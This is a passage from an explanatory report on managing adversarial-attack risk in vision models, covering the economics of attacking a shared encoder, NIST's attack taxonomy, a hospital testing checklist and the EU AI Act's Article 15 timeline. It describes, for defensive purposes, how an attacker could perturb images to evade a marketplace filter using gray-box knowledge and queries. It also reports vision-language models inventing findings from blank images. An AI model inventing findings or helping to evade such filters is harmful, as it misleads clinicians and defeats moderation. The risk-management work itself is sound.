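*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Many were demonstrations by academics. Some wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants, and defenders could have largely prevented others with measures outside machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, also points out that attackers have other methods and that the usual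 research assumptions may not fit deployed vision models.

Researchers who study network intrusion detectors have reached a similar view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues' summary, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. This may not hold for images, because an attacker can change every pixel of a photograph, whereas network traffic has to obey technical rules that make it hard to alter.

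The phishing study examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-calculated perturbation could make the detector classify a fake page as genuine with high confidence, and the sample would have excluded such a page.

The main argument for taking calculated attacks seriously is that many products share the same encoder. Suppose an attack costs *C* to develop, brings a gain of *G* on each product where it works, and works on a share *s* of the *m* products built on that encoder. It pays if

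$$s\,m\,G>C$$

If an attack costs $20,000, gains $1,000 from each product it succeeds against and works half the time, the attacker loses money on a single product but makes a profit once more than 40 products use the encoder. If every company had trained its own encoder, the attacker might have to pay much of the cost again for each one. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models. They also note that recent attacks using only a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

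How much adversarial perturbations matter depends on the use. A seller of banned goods can profit repeatedly from one perturbation that evades a marketplace's filter, and many marketplaces may run similar filters. There is no obvious way to profit similarly from altering chest X-rays at 40 hospitals.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy helps a company describe the attackers it expects. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or predict, the possible goals are to make the service unavailable, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. Capabilities include changing the training data, changing the input to a finished model, and sending it queries. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system to almost nothing.

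The seller of banned goods wants the filter to give a wrong result, and can change the input and send queries. If the filter uses a public encoder, the seller may know everything about the encoder and nothing about the rest of the system, which the taxonomy calls "gray-box" knowledge. Because the seller can send queries, one possible countermeasure is to limit how many similar pictures one account can submit.

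Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to deliberate attacks and explicitly exclude inaccuracy that no attacker caused, so a company that works only from their report would not test for lost images, shortcuts or unfamiliar scanners. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to accept.

### Testing before deployment

Suppose a hospital wants a model to move chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung to the front of the queue. Before the tests begin, the hospital has to decide which error rates it would accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves.

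**1. Local images with trusted labels.** The hospital collects recent X-rays from its own machines. Where specialists often disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests basing labels on sources such as the consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests, and the patient's later outcome. If the model misses none of *n* collapsed lungs, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, so the hospital needs 300 confirmed cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. Deployment should stop if the upper limit is above the rate the hospital chose.

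**2. Testers repeat the requests without the patient's X-ray.** They send each request with no image, with a blank image and with another patient's X-ray, using the product's normal prompt because telling the model to guess can change its answers. Even one invented finding should delay the launch until an input check blocks such requests. If the model finds collapsed lungs almost as well without the X-rays, the referral notes probably reveal the diagnosis, and the hospital can't rely on the result of the first step until it has removed those clues.

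**3. Results by subgroup.** The groups should cover scanner type and hospital department as well as patients' age and sex. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a model that works at one institution can fail at another because scanners, settings, patients and working routines differ. The hospital should leave a group's X-rays in the normal queue if the group's results fall below the minimum or if it has too few images to test.

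**4. Changed backgrounds and counterfactuals.** Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Testers can digitally remove the tube from some X-rays and add one to X-rays of healthy lungs. If the model's answer changes with the tube, deployment should stop, because the model is finding patients whom doctors are already treating. Testers can also compare X-rays of the same patient before and after the lung collapsed, where the answer should change.

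**5. A stated perturbation budget.** A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it states the perturbation budget, the attack and the attacker's access, for example a budget of 4/255, an attack adapted to the defence and full access to the encoder. A brief test may be enough for the hospital, but a marketplace needs a thorough one, which should also include cropping, blurring and written labels. If attacks succeed too often, the marketplace can still use the model to sort pictures for moderators but shouldn't let it approve pictures on its own.

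**6. Abstention.** A model should decline when the image can't support an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested a training method for this in 15 runs on 10 base models. A judge compared each answer with a caption of the image shown, and the researchers checked its verdicts against 420 human labels. Before training, the models invented answers for 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images. After training, they did so for 3% to 18%. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the expected type, and the trained models also refused some valid images. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of 99,900 valid requests, staff have to deal with 1,998 of them. The hospital should narrow the model's use if staff can't keep up, or if the refusals fall mainly on one group of patients.

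**7. Monitoring.** The model first runs without showing doctors its output, so it can't affect care. After launch, specialists keep checking a random sample. If they check 100 cases a week and the normal error rate is 5%, they will usually find between 1 and 9 errors. Ten or more should trigger an investigation. If the true rate doubled to 10%, they would find at least ten errors in about 55% of weeks, so the hospital would probably notice within two or three weeks. The hospital should repeat the tests from the first step when it gets a new scanner or a new version of the model.

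### Performance in use

Most published evidence comes from stored images. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* reports that models for retinal diseases detected 88 to 96% of cases and correctly cleared 85 to 93% of healthy eyes. Several also performed well on data from outside the original collection. *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* finds similar support for four ultrasound systems, including EchoPrime, but stresses that such results don't establish any effect on routine decisions or on patients. Establishing those effects requires a prospective study, which follows the system in use.

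Even specialised devices rarely have evidence from after their launch. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the best available evidence for products that analyse eye images. LumineticsCore, which is also supported by a randomised trial, and Retmarker Screening had post-market evidence. Thirteen others on the list had none, and for some of those the best evidence was a test on stored images.

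*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. In a silent run from May to July 2025, the system processed 884 new notes and performed worse than it had on older ones. Its severity ratings matched those of human reviewers for only 62% of the new notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. The system reads text, so these results don't measure how much a vision model's performance would drop, but vision models also face changes in scanners and patients.

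*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent runs can reveal technical faults and measure accuracy on new cases, but can't directly show whether the system saves specialists any work.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* web page) requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. They must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through a backup. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

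The article sets no minimum accuracy or perturbation budget and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could therefore report a high average accuracy that is a poor guide to the system's accuracy on a particular hospital's patients. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer agreement between the legal terms and those used in machine learning research.

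None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

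Some products fall outside Article 15 even though the Act classes them as high-risk. Under the Act's original wording, which ETO AGORA reproduces, only a few articles apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 isn't one of them. That section includes two- and three-wheel vehicles, according to a copy of the list published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the Omnibus moved machinery there. Whether content moderation and screen-reading agents are high-risk depends on what they are for, and processing images isn't enough by itself.

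Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.
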